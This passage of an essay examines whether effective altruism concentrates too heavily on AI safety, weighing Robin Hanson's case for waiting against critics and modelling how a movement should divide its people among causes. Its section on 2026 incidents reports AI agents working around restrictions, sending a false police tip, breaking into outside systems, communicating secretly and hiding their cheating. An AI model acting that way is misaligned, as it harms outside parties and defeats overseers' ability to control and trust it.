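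Conference attendance is even less informative. EA Global London drew 1,596 people in June 2025, the most of any conference in the series so far, according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025). *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs these conferences, put the movement's growth that year at 20 to 25 percent. So the movement as a whole is not shrinking, but neither figure shows how many of the people work on AI. The commenter who described mid-career members complained that people outside AI increasingly spend these conferences explaining their work to others who can rarely help them. That is one person's experience, but it would be easy to check if attendees stated their cause when they registered.

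Even for a careful count, it would be hard to decide who belongs to the movement. AI's measured share of the movement can change without anyone changing jobs. Some people who work on AI have stopped calling themselves effective altruists, which lowers the share, while others have drifted away because they work on something else, which raises it.

### The change at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is the organisation best placed to affect what able newcomers choose. It announced its new focus in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), posted on 20 March 2025. It made the change mainly because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence the outcome before governments and companies settled on laws and norms,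 and it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly while also covering everything else.

80,000 Hours' advisers already gave preference to people interested in AI, so little changed for them. Its podcast had covered many subjects and had to change more. Old articles on other causes stayed online, though perhaps less prominently. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was making a bet that might fail, and invited others to set up careers services for causes such as nuclear security.

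When Rethink Priorities asked the movement's leaders in 2024 whether effective altruists should promote AI safety more than their other ideas, slightly more disagreed than agreed. Leaders had been more favourable the year before, although the group surveyed was different.

The best-known complaint came later in 2025, in an essay about the movement losing its way. Its author said that prominent effective altruists now saw themselves only as people working on AI safety, and that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done". The author worried partly about people who would do more good elsewhere, for instance because they care deeply about animals and are good at helping them, and partly about the quality of work on AI. People who join because AI is a hot topic may never learn why the movement chose it, and so might settle for useful but minor projects. The author had met graduates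 of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that AI might threaten human survival.

Koehler, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that people and organisations had always needed some intermediate goal in order to do good. That is a reasonable defence of a small organisation. It works less well for a whole movement, because if nearly everyone adopts the same intermediate goal, few people are left who would notice if it was the wrong one.

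Reardon develops this argument in his 2026 essay. He thinks effective altruism was already becoming more professional, and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered more than anything else, before the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was the movement's most celebrated young donor. After the scandal, many members retreated into AI safety, a respectable field that newcomers could join without making wider commitments. Reardon calls that a worthwhile experiment, but he wants the movement to teach people to compare problems for themselves and then let them choose.

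Commenters under the essay disagreed about whether people outside AI still have a place in the movement. One said that the talented people best equipped to correct its course were less and less likely to join, and that funding for their projects had dried up. Another replied with a list of growing funds and programmes in global health, climate and animal welfare. The first admitted overstating the point, but maintained that individual researchers could find far fewer fellowships and small grants than five years earlier. That commenter gave the example of Forethought, a research organisation that once supported dozens of doctoral students from many fields and now studies the transition to superintelligent AI. The two accounts are compatible, since growth in large grants to charities does little for individual researchers seeking fellowships.

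An earlier *EA Survey* asked members whether they would still have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of those who answered, 57 percent thought it at least probable, but almost a third thought it more likely that they would not have. People are bad at guessing what they would have done, and the survey reached only those who did join. Still, the answers suggest that an organisation that presents only AI could lose a substantial minority of the recruits who come for other reasons.

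### Whether the ablest people choose AI

None of these figures is adjusted for ability. Two effective altruists, Gavin and Jan, raised the issue in *We can do better than argmax*, which argues that a community should spread its people over several causes even when everyone agrees which is best. Both spend most of their time on AI, and they said the movement had made it high status to work on AI, as 80,000 Hours recommends, and not very high status to do anything else.

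One reader thought too few effective altruists worked on AI and worried that the post would persuade people to stay out of the field. Another replied that too few people overall worked on aligning AI, but that too large a fraction of effective altruists did. The first reader still thought the fraction was too small, and was most confident of this for "talent-weighted EAs". In this reader's view, many of the movement's best thinkers went into grantmaking, philosophy and general research on the long-term future, and AI safety suffered from poor thinking as a result.

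Another commenter took the opposite view of where the best people were going, saying that whole areas of effective altruism were progressing slowly because their best people kept leaving for AI alignment. Technical biosecurity and perhaps forecasting seemed to be exceptions. The commenter thought some of the areas losing people might be critical to making AI go well, but was still not sure the allocation was wrong, given how important alignment is.

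Part of this disagreement is about who counts as working on AI safety. The first reader counted a grantmaker or a philosopher as a loss to AI safety, but many grantmakers at Coefficient Giving now work only on AI, and Forethought's philosophers write about superintelligence. Including them, rather than counting only alignment researchers, would put far more of the movement's most talented people in AI and make the first reader's complaint look weaker.

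Researchers could test whether effective altruism's abler members are more likely to choose AI by studying people whose ability was assessed before they chose a cause, such as everyone who applied to 80,000 Hours for advice in a given year. They could then compare the proportion working in AI five years later among the strongest tenth with the proportion among the rest. Assessing ability first would prevent the prestige of the chosen field from influencing the assessment. 80,000 Hours and the larger fellowships may hold suitable records, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

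Engagement is the nearest substitute for a measure of ability. Highly engaged members favour AI more than less engaged members do, and more of them work full time on a cause (42 percent, compared with 12 percent). AI therefore probably has a larger share of the movement's most committed workers than of its members as a whole. But commitment is different from ability, and a brilliant economist who gives a tenth of her salary to GiveWell may count as less engaged.

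Whether that share is too large depends partly on how much more an exceptional person adds in AI safety than elsewhere. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, which supports the view that AI still needs more talent. But it is a funder with a lot of money to spend, and its claim also covers biosecurity.

Employers could provide better evidence. Rethink Priorities asked the leaders in its 2024 survey how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. If managers in AI safety gave much higher figures than managers in biosecurity or animal welfare, that would be a good reason to think that the most able people are more valuable in AI. But the survey was far too small for such a comparison, it drew mostly on organisations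 that build the movement, and some respondents found the questions too difficult.

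## Whether the work comes too early

Adding talented people to AI safety does little good if nobody can yet do useful work there, and Hanson has long thought that nobody can. His argument looked fairly strong in 2019, when he expected human-level AI to take at least a century. It looks much weaker in 2026, although events have supported parts of it.

### The argument for waiting

Hanson gave his reasons in the 2019 interview and again in his 2022 essay. They amount to these premises:

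- People who work on the problem later will know more about it. In 2019 nobody knew how human-level AI would be designed, who would sell it or on what terms.
- Resources grow if people save them. Hanson wrote that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later.
- Useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers can go through the plans of a nuclear plant and ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts, but they can't do this for a plant that nobody has designed.
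- Problems nearly always show themselves before it is too late. Nobody had to foresee every kind of car crash, because each real crash was small and people could learn from it.
- Human-level AI is at least a century away and is unlikely to arrive without warning.

If all this is right, the dozen to a hundred people whom Hanson would accept are enough until AI is near. He suggested to AI Impacts that experts list the hard problems in AI and record which ones machines could handle, so that somebody would notice when few were left. He acknowledged that some problems need early action. For example, two countries may do better to agree, before either has a new weapon, that neither will build it. But he thought such cases were rare, and he wanted people who favour early work on AI to show that AI is one of them.

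Bergal told Hanson she had often heard the reply that even if AI is distant, people can use the time to build up a field of researchers. Hanson said it makes sense to build up a field only just before one wants to use it. He asked her to imagine somebody in the year 1000 setting people to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. Any field they founded would have had nothing useful to do for centuries.

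The analogy is persuasive only if AI is as distant now as nuclear weapons were in the year 1000. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and people who had begun to study nuclear war then would not have been wasting their time. The analogy therefore illustrates Hanson's long forecast but gives no reason to believe it. It does suggest, though, that work on building a field should start about as far in advance as the building takes, which is a useful rule.

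The premise about saving also depends on the date. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century but only $1.2 million in four years. The premise also applies much better to money than to people. A researcher who spends 2026 on something else has no extra year to give in 2046, though she may have learned something useful or earned money to donate. Nor do savings help after a catastrophe. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* compares safety research with airbags, which people pay for before the crash. Using work by Chad Jones, a growth economist now at Anthropic, it argues that if AI might become far more powerful, society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does.

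### Lumpiness

The chance of a surprise depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness. Progress is lumpy if it comes in a few large jumps and smooth if it comes in many small steps. Hanson began arguing about this in the 2000s with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who shared a blog with him at the time. Yudkowsky described a scenario called "foom", in which one unremarkable AI system suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. If that could happen at any time, people have to prepare now, because they will have no chance to do so afterwards. Hanson agreed with this reasoning but thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated the probability of such a jump.

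He explained the point to AI Impacts with an example in which human-level AI takes two centuries to arrive on average. If it comes in a single random jump, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, which is high enough to justify doing something now in case it happens next year. If progress consists of many small steps, however, the total time will vary by perhaps 10 percent, so AI will arrive after 180 to 220 years, and the chance of its arriving next year is practically nil.

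A simple model shows how fast the danger of an early surprise falls as the number of steps rises. Suppose AI needs several equal steps, one after another, each with a constant chance of being finished in any given year. The table gives the chance of finishing them all within ten years.

| Number of steps | If the average total wait is 200 years | If the average total wait is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
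| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 59% |
| 4 | less than 0.01% | 57% |

Going from one step to four makes an early arrival almost impossible if the expected wait is two centuries, but hardly changes the odds if it is ten years. Smooth progress is therefore reassuring only to someone who already knows that the arrival is far off.

Hanson's evidence that progress is smooth came mostly from outside AI. He said that in every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, which suggests that knowledge grows through many small contributions. The best locomotives since about 1800 also improved fairly steadily. He recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, was on trend after accounting for its computing power, although it had looked like a jump.

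Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded to the interview later in 2019 in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*. He pointed out that mathematics has the same pattern of citations as other fields. Yet for a century nobody knew how close a proof of the Poincaré conjecture was, until Grigori Perelman announced one in 2002. Byrnes is right that citations are poor evidence here. They reflect how researchers distribute credit, which can be spread widely across a field even when one private project is about to cross an important threshold.

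Still, AI has mostly progressed since then as Hanson expected. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes it as getting "gradually but relentlessly" more useful every month for years. In a later episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence up to July and found that even Anthropic's Mythos model, whose results shocked him, was only about three months ahead of the existing trend. Nothing like foom has happened, though Yudkowsky can reply that it still might.

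However, small improvements can make AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, useful within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying some newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change to agents making fewer mistakes at each step of a task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 13 percent of such tasks. At 99.5 percent it will finish 61 percent. Such sudden changes are a problem for Hanson's plan to let experienced researchers say when AI is near, since even Karpathy did not see useful agents coming two months ahead.

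### How far away AGI looks in 2026

Hanson's estimate of a century or more has fared worst. He based it on AI researchers' reports of how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, and calculated how long the rest would take at that rate. When researchers were asked directly in surveys, they answered about fifty years. Hanson distrusted that answer because they gave dates about twice as distant for when most people would lose their jobs.

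Most current forecasts are far shorter than either figure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

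Both men work for a company that sells AI and benefits from excitement about it. But people with less to gain also expect AGI much sooner than Hanson did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, gave it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He left a 25 percent chance for later dates partly because, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, he might be fundamentally wrong about everything. Christiano, who now works on AI for the US government, wrote in March that dates one to four years away were consistent with existing trends. According to Wiblin, the main disagreement within the industry is between people who think superintelligence might arrive in 2028 and people who think it is still 15 to 25 years away, which is still far sooner than the century Hanson expected.

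The evidence behind these forecasts is good but incomplete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. A broader index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 40 tests, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. Hanson had said that past rates of progress would stop being a guide if the tools, people and incentives in AI changed, and they clearly have.

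Software tasks are unusually easy to train AI for because they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Wiblin found AI much worse at messy work such as running a business. The bank balance of a San Francisco shop managed by an AI based on Claude had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. He also expects progress to slow around 2030, when the industry will already be using a large fraction of the world's new chips. He therefore thinks AGI could easily take until the mid-2030s, although he finds fully automated AI research plausible by 2028.

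Hanson had not changed his mind when he was interviewed in 2026 for Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He said that bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every thirty years for more than a century, and that he does not think this one is the last. If the next burst comes on schedule, human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s at the earliest. He still expects gradual changes that people can adapt to.

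But Hanson also told Info-Tech that any burst might be the last and that people should prepare for the possibility, for instance by selling insurance against losing one's job to a robot. This concession matters more than his best guess, because even a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years is a risk of about 1 percent a year, twice the risk that seemed to call for action in his own two-century example. But he would keep the effort roughly proportional to the probability.

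### Reasons to start early even if progress is smooth

In 2022 Hanson said it puzzled him that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden jump and still thought AI risk urgent. He asked why early work on controlling AI is especially valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* complained that Hanson gave his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. Christiano, for one, expects smooth progress and still worries that AI systems might seize power. Byrnes had already offered three reasons for starting early that don't depend on a sudden jump.

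He argued first that safety research may take longer than AGI does. If AGI takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5, the world is in trouble however gradually AGI arrives. Hanson could answer that later researchers will know more and work faster. In a hypothetical case, AGI is 20 years away and the safety research would take 25 years at today's pace, but in ten years people will know enough to work twice as fast. Researchers who wait until then will finish in 22.5 years instead of 25. But those who start now can use the new knowledge too. They will have done ten years' worth of the work by then and will finish the other fifteen in seven and a half, so they will be done in 17.5 years, before AGI arrives. Even if their first ten years of work prove worthless, they will finish no later than those who waited. Waiting saves money and effort, but it gets the answer sooner only if early mistakes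 would mislead later researchers.

Byrnes also thought that early design choices close off options. Some kinds of AGI may be much harder to make safe than others, and the world can fairly easily agree to try another approach while a dangerous one is still decades from success, but not once somebody has posted working code on the internet. The industry has committed heavily to its present approach since 2019, which fits this worry. Wiblin puts its capital spending on AI at about $600 billion in 2026. It is less clear that early research could have made any difference. A few hundred safety researchers with a good argument might not have persuaded the companies to develop something else, and nobody yet knows whether another approach would have been safer.

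He also argued that people can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* he imagined a decade or two of worsening accidents. The remedies people propose either don't work or make the AI less useful, so developers keep experimenting with the more powerful designs. Some countries try to regulate the research, while others tell themselves that a more capable AI will understand people better and cause less trouble.

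Hanson had more faith in ordinary incentives. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers wanted to go, he wrote, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. Liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders when somebody loses control of an AI that drives a car or flies a plane. These safeguards are sensible for failures that the owner can see and the insurer can afford, but they offer little protection against a system that conceals what it is doing, or against damage so great that nobody would be left to pay.

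### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems misbehaved outside the laboratory in 2026, which partly tests Hanson's premise that problems become apparent in time. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

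In one such case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

A more serious case involved OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two sceptics of AI catastrophe, says that the agents communicated secretly on message boards, violated their instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They may be right, but this matters little for Hanson's argument, because the agents did things their instructions forbade and tried to hide them.

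These incidents partly support Hanson. Much as he predicted, AI systems have failed publicly and on a small scale well before any catastrophe, giving researchers real cases to study. But his taxi firm noticed its problem quickly, whereas the false tip went undetected or unreported for two months at a company that specialises in safety. Anthropic's response also fits Byrnes's point, because cutting off the internet prevents a repetition during tests but does not teach a model to respect restrictions when it goes back online.

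Hanson told Info-Tech that "not much is going wrong at all" with AI, so it was a bad time to create new regulation. He may have been speaking before the worst of these incidents came to light. He also said that regulation tends to do the least harm when it addresses concrete problems that have occurred repeatedly. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had repeatedly got around restrictions on real computer systems, so by his standard there was now something concrete to work on.

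### Crying wolf

Another of Hanson's reasons for keeping quiet until AI is near was that false alarms make people ignore true ones. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts had been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years. When the right time comes, people may wait too long because they have heard the claim before. Warnings that the robots are coming had been repeated in the same way for at least seventy years.

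Hanson thought experts could still warn about risks. An engineer who says a pipe could break and should be strengthened keeps her credibility if it holds, but she loses it if she said the pipe would break soon. Specialists in computer security can give the careful kind of warning because no crowd of amateurs joins in. In AI risk, Hanson thought, the fans drown out the experts, who can't control the message.

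Byrnes had a different impression of what people in the field were saying. Nearly everything he had read in favour of AI safety included the caveat that nobody knows when AGI will come. He admitted, though, that many people who worked on it full time privately gave a high probability to AGI within ten or twenty years. By 2026 they were saying so publicly. Legg made his forecast in public and gave a date, and sceptics will certainly remember it if 2028 comes without anything resembling AGI.

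So far the warnings do not seem to have made officials stop listening. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (October 2026), Shapira discussed a presidential summit with the heads of AI companies and a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days earlier, METR had testified to the US Senate about misbehaviour by AI agents. It is hard to know whether years of warnings prepared officials to take these incidents seriously or whether the incidents would have been enough by themselves.

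Some people have become harder to convince, including two writers in Breakthrough Journal who complain of breathless reports about AI agents that are soon debunked. They also say they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones, and they bring the same suspicion to AI. Part of their distrust therefore comes from false alarms about the environment, which AI safety researchers could not have prevented by waiting. The two writers have not stopped listening, though, since they accept that AI agents can do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals.

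The crying-wolf argument is also a stronger reason for researchers to be cautious in public than for keeping their number small, because the number of researchers doesn't determine whether they raise false alarms.

### Whether the early work was useful

A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* bluntly restated Hanson's premise about concrete designs, writing that people cannot research the safety of technology that does not exist. Nobody seems to have assessed systematically whether the early research was useful. Byrnes's article would be a good starting point for such an assessment, because it lists problems on which he thought people could make real progress in 2019.

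Early AI safety researchers studied how to make AGI safe if developers build it with methods like the deep reinforcement learning of the time, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. That proved a good choice, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their agents. Other questions were more speculative, such as how to make AGI safe if it works like a human brain, or what kind of society people should want after AGI. Researchers may still need answers to these questions, but they have had little chance to test any.

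Bergal mentioned further examples in the same year, all on the assumption that AGI would resemble existing systems. They included interpretability, now a large part of safety research, and Christiano's plan to have AI systems check slightly smarter ones. Wiblin's podcast has since devoted an episode to whether it is crazy that every AI company plans to "use AI to make AI safe". These ideas are popular, but they may not work, and companies might have thought of them later anyway.

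The clearest success of early work came before Hanson's interview. In 2017, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two attempts at a task was better. They developed the method on simple simulated robots and video games, years before anyone had built a modern chatbot. Companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions.

This history supports much of Hanson's premise. The work that carried over best dealt with real learning systems, while the more abstract research, such as the new decision theory, has no obvious use in the products companies now sell. But he seems to have looked for concrete systems too far in the future, since crude versions of today's AI already existed in 2017 and people could learn from them. Waiting is still reasonable for problems that will arise only in systems very different from today's, if researchers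 can't find a smaller version to study.

### Whether a hundred people would have been enough

Hanson's upper limit of a hundred researchers was close to the size of the field when he spoke, if Transformer's figure for 2018 is right. His advice on researchers therefore amounted to keeping the field about the same size.

If people had followed his rule of building a field only just before it is wanted, this one might have stayed at 100 people until the end of 2025, when the new coding agents surprised nearly everyone. If it had then grown by 20 to 40 percent a year, as the real field did, it would have reached 1,100 people, McAleese's total for 2025, between 2033 and 2039. Alexander gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034, and Hassabis expects it well before that.

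A field can grow faster in an emergency. Donors now have far more money for AI safety than they had in 2019, and the rapid growth in safety papers suggests that many machine-learning researchers could switch to the subject within months. Experienced supervisors take longer to train. They were already scarce at the end of 2025, and most of today's supervisors must have started working on AI safety when Hanson thought it was too early.

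## How a group should divide its people among problems

Even if AI safety can use more people now, a community still has to decide how to divide its members among AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and problems that nobody has studied yet. Hanson's simple rule for this is a special case of a more general rule, under which a community can sometimes be right to put nearly everyone on a single problem.

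### Effort in proportion to probability

Hanson told AI Impacts that effort should be roughly proportional to how likely each scenario is, with a "kicker" for extreme consequences. He would begin by listing scenarios with their probabilities and dividing people accordingly. Once people had explored a scenario enough to see whether it was unusually extreme, he would move some effort towards or away from it.

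He would keep this adjustment small, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is before studying it at length. The value of early work depends on how bad the outcome would be and on how much influence people have at each point along the way. Estimating that value means multiplying these quantities, so their errors compound. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of three, their product is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven.

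Long's reason for a large kicker was that AI may be the only known danger that could destroy all value. Hanson called this hyperbole, since anything that killed everyone would destroy whatever value humanity might have created. He also doubted that AI threatens human values much more than ordinary history does, since history has already changed them enormously.

Uncertainty about how much worse one scenario is than another can justify reducing the extra weight given to the worse one, but it is a weak reason to remove that weight entirely. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and the best estimate is that one is ten times as bad as the other. Someone who only half trusts that estimate might use the square root of ten instead, and would still give the worse scenario about three times the effort.

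Byrnes raised a different objection in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, asking what would fill the 19 chapters of Hanson's proposed book that were not about AI risk. He could see only two main possibilities. Either technological development stops forever, or AGI becomes central to everything people do, good and bad. He thought the second much more likely. Hanson has written a book about whole-brain emulations, working copies of human minds on computers, but Byrnes expected even emulations to invent AGI eventually. His own version of the book would spend most of its chapters on AGI and the rest on disasters, such as nuclear winter or plagues, that permanently end technological civilisation.

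Byrnes did not dispute the rule itself. If AGI matters in most possible futures, dividing effort proportionally means giving it most of the attention, so the two men mainly disagree about the probabilities.

One commenter answered Byrnes's question by naming *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. About 20 of its 22 chapters cover big risks, and only one of those is about AI. There are clearly many other risks to study, but a table of contents doesn't show how likely each one is.

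A better reply to Byrnes is that his second category is very broad. Another commenter pointed out that if emulation came first, AGI might arrive as a steady extension of human intelligence, which would be much less dangerous. Byrnes also counted research on brain-computer interfaces as AGI safety, and wondered whether Hanson meant something narrower by "AI risk". Byrnes's definition makes a large share easy to justify, but that share would include work on many of the scenarios Hanson wants people to study. The two might agree on most of what a good book should cover and still disagree about how many of its chapters count as AI risk.

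### How quickly extra people lose their value

A group can't divide its people by probability alone, because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first, who could choose the most promising work. Suppose each problem has a weight, w, that combines its probability, what is at stake and how much people can do about it. If n people already work on the problem, the next person adds w × n^(−η), where η measures how fast returns diminish.

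A division is best when nobody could do more good by moving to another problem, so the next person must add the same amount of good on every problem. Setting w × n^(−η) equal to the same constant for every problem and solving for n shows that n should be proportional to w^(1/η). The table applies this rule to three problems with weights of 6, 3 and 1.

| η | Effect of doubling the staff on what the next person adds | Best division |
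|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | about 78%, 20% and 2% |
| 1 | falls by half | 60%, 30% and 10% |
| 2 | falls by 75% | about 47%, 33% and 19% |

When η is 1, each problem's share of people matches its weight. If returns diminish more slowly than that, people should concentrate on the top problem, and as η approaches zero, nearly all of them should work on it.

Hanson's rule is the case where η is 1 and the weights depend mostly on probability. There is some support for an η of 1. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, as they do when η is 1, so every doubling of effort does about the same amount of good.

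Hanson's choice of weights is harder to defend. Two scenarios may be equally likely and equally terrible, yet fifty researchers may be able to greatly reduce the danger from one and do nothing about the other. He considers this leverage only as part of the kicker, which he wants to keep small.

### When others are already at work

The general rule describes the ideal division of everyone who works on these problems, but a community can direct only its own members. In the following invented example, a community has 200 people to place, η is 1, and the three problems have the same weights as before. Outsiders already work on all three.

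| | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Outsiders at work | 10 | 300 | 100 |
| What the next person adds (w ÷ n) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same, after all 200 members join the first problem | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of all 610 people by then | 34% | 49% | 16% |
| Ideal share | 60% | 30% | 10% |

All 200 members should take the first problem, because even the last of them adds nearly three times as much there as on either of the others. The problem would still have little more than half of its ideal share, though a critic who looked only at the community might call its focus an obsession. The community could grow to 590 members before anyone should choose something else.

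Effective altruism may be in a similar position with AI. Few people work on AI safety compared with AI as a whole, whereas governments and large foundations already spend heavily on global health. A movement can therefore be right to divide its people unevenly, but the example doesn't show that effective altruism is right to do so, because nobody knows how much weight each problem deserves.

The conclusion also depends on few outsiders working on the first problem. If there were 600 of them instead of 10, the next person would add 0.01 on any of the three problems, and the community should divide its members 120, 60 and 20. AI safety has attracted many newcomers in the past few years. A movement that was right to concentrate on it in 2020 may have less reason to do so now, and its newest members can change direction most easily.

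Hanson's rule works best for a group that does nearly all the work on a problem itself. Futurists come close to that on brain emulation, which few other people study, but not on climate change. If they followed the rule literally, they would spend too much time on likely scenarios that thousands of professionals already cover. His advice to explore scenarios that few people have looked at is sound, but neglect is a better reason for it than probability.

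### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours reasons in much the same way when it ranks problems. Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. It estimates the good that one more person would do by multiplying three quantities:

- Importance, or scale, is the good done for each percent of the problem that people solve.
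- Tractability, or solvability, is the percentage of the problem they solve for each percent by which they increase the resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the resources. A newcomer adds 1 percent to a field of 100 people and 0.01 percent to a field of 10,000.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person. If tractability stays the same as a field grows, importance times tractability is the weight w, neglectedness is 1/n, and the framework is the formula above with η = 1.

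The organisation scores each quantity on a scale where two more points mean ten times the value. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 gets 6. By McAleese's counts, AI safety grew from 400 people to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025. That growth would lower its neglectedness score by almost a point, so if nothing else had changed, another person in 2025 would add a little over a third of what one added in 2022.

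Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that 80,000 Hours' scores in 2016 made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-scoring of ten areas. 80,000 Hours warns readers not to take such ratios literally. It says it doesn't believe the differences of up to 10,000 times that its scores imply, partly because work on an unpromising problem may turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, although three points nominally mean a factor of about 30.

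It also admits that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Anyone who wants a cause to rank well can therefore define it narrowly and compare it with something broad.

Ranking problems by how much one more person would add suits a single reader, but 80,000 Hours gives the same ranking to thousands of people, who together can change the allocation it was based on. Its framework article therefore advises a large group to spread out over several problems, with each member considering what they do better than the others, though someone who reads only the ranking will miss this advice.

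### Where neglectedness misleads

Neglect is a sign of high value only if returns diminish, and critics have found several kinds of problem where they may not. *Against neglectedness* describes what it calls clustered value problems, in which people do little good until they finish the whole task. A vaccine is one example, and safe AI may be another. If the task needs a fixed amount of work, the last piece is worth as much as the first, so the fact that many people already work on it is no reason to avoid it.

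Nobody knows how much work AI safety needs, which weakens this objection. Suppose it needs between 100 and a million researcher-years, with every tenfold range equally likely. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, but going from 10,000 to 11,000 raises it by only 1 point. The expected returns diminish even though the benefit would come all at once.

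*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes a farmer who wants to clear heavy lumps of hardened magma from her field. Moving a lump takes two workers. If she hires one, sees no result and assumes that the next would be equally useless, she will never clear the field. She should consider what a team could do. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the team might have formed, so two workers who move a lump each get credit for half of it.

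Côté and Steuwer mainly criticise the way effective altruists assess charities, which they think is biased against attempts to change institutions and customs. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. Campaigners who had measured their progress shortly before that point might have concluded that they were wasting their time. AI governance probably has similar thresholds, since half a treaty may be worth very little. But Côté and Steuwer concede that calculating Shapley values takes far more information than anyone has about aid, and the same is surely true of AI.

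In an April 2026 essay, Feng argued that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, in which early effort achieves little, later effort achieves a lot, and then the gains level off. Diminishing returns are a fair assumption for bed nets, because each net protects people whether or not anyone hands out another. Feng's main counterexample to diminishing returns is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and further investment keeps making it cheaper. This example is weaker than it seems, because the price of solar panels has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time total production has doubled, so each further cut takes more panels than the last.

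The beginning of the S-curve is more relevant to AI safety. As *A cause can be too neglected* points out, new causes require set-up work. The first person to work on one may have to find a funder, write the introductory papers and persuade colleagues that the problem exists before doing anything about it. In AI safety, most of this work is already done, which partly offsets the disadvantage of the field being more crowded.

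Some aims also require many people. *Neglectedness is overrated*, from June 2025, uses the abolition of slavery as its main example, because abolitionists won by building a mass movement around an obvious wrong. That may be a good model for a public campaign about AI, which depends on having many supporters, but it is a poor one for interpretability research.

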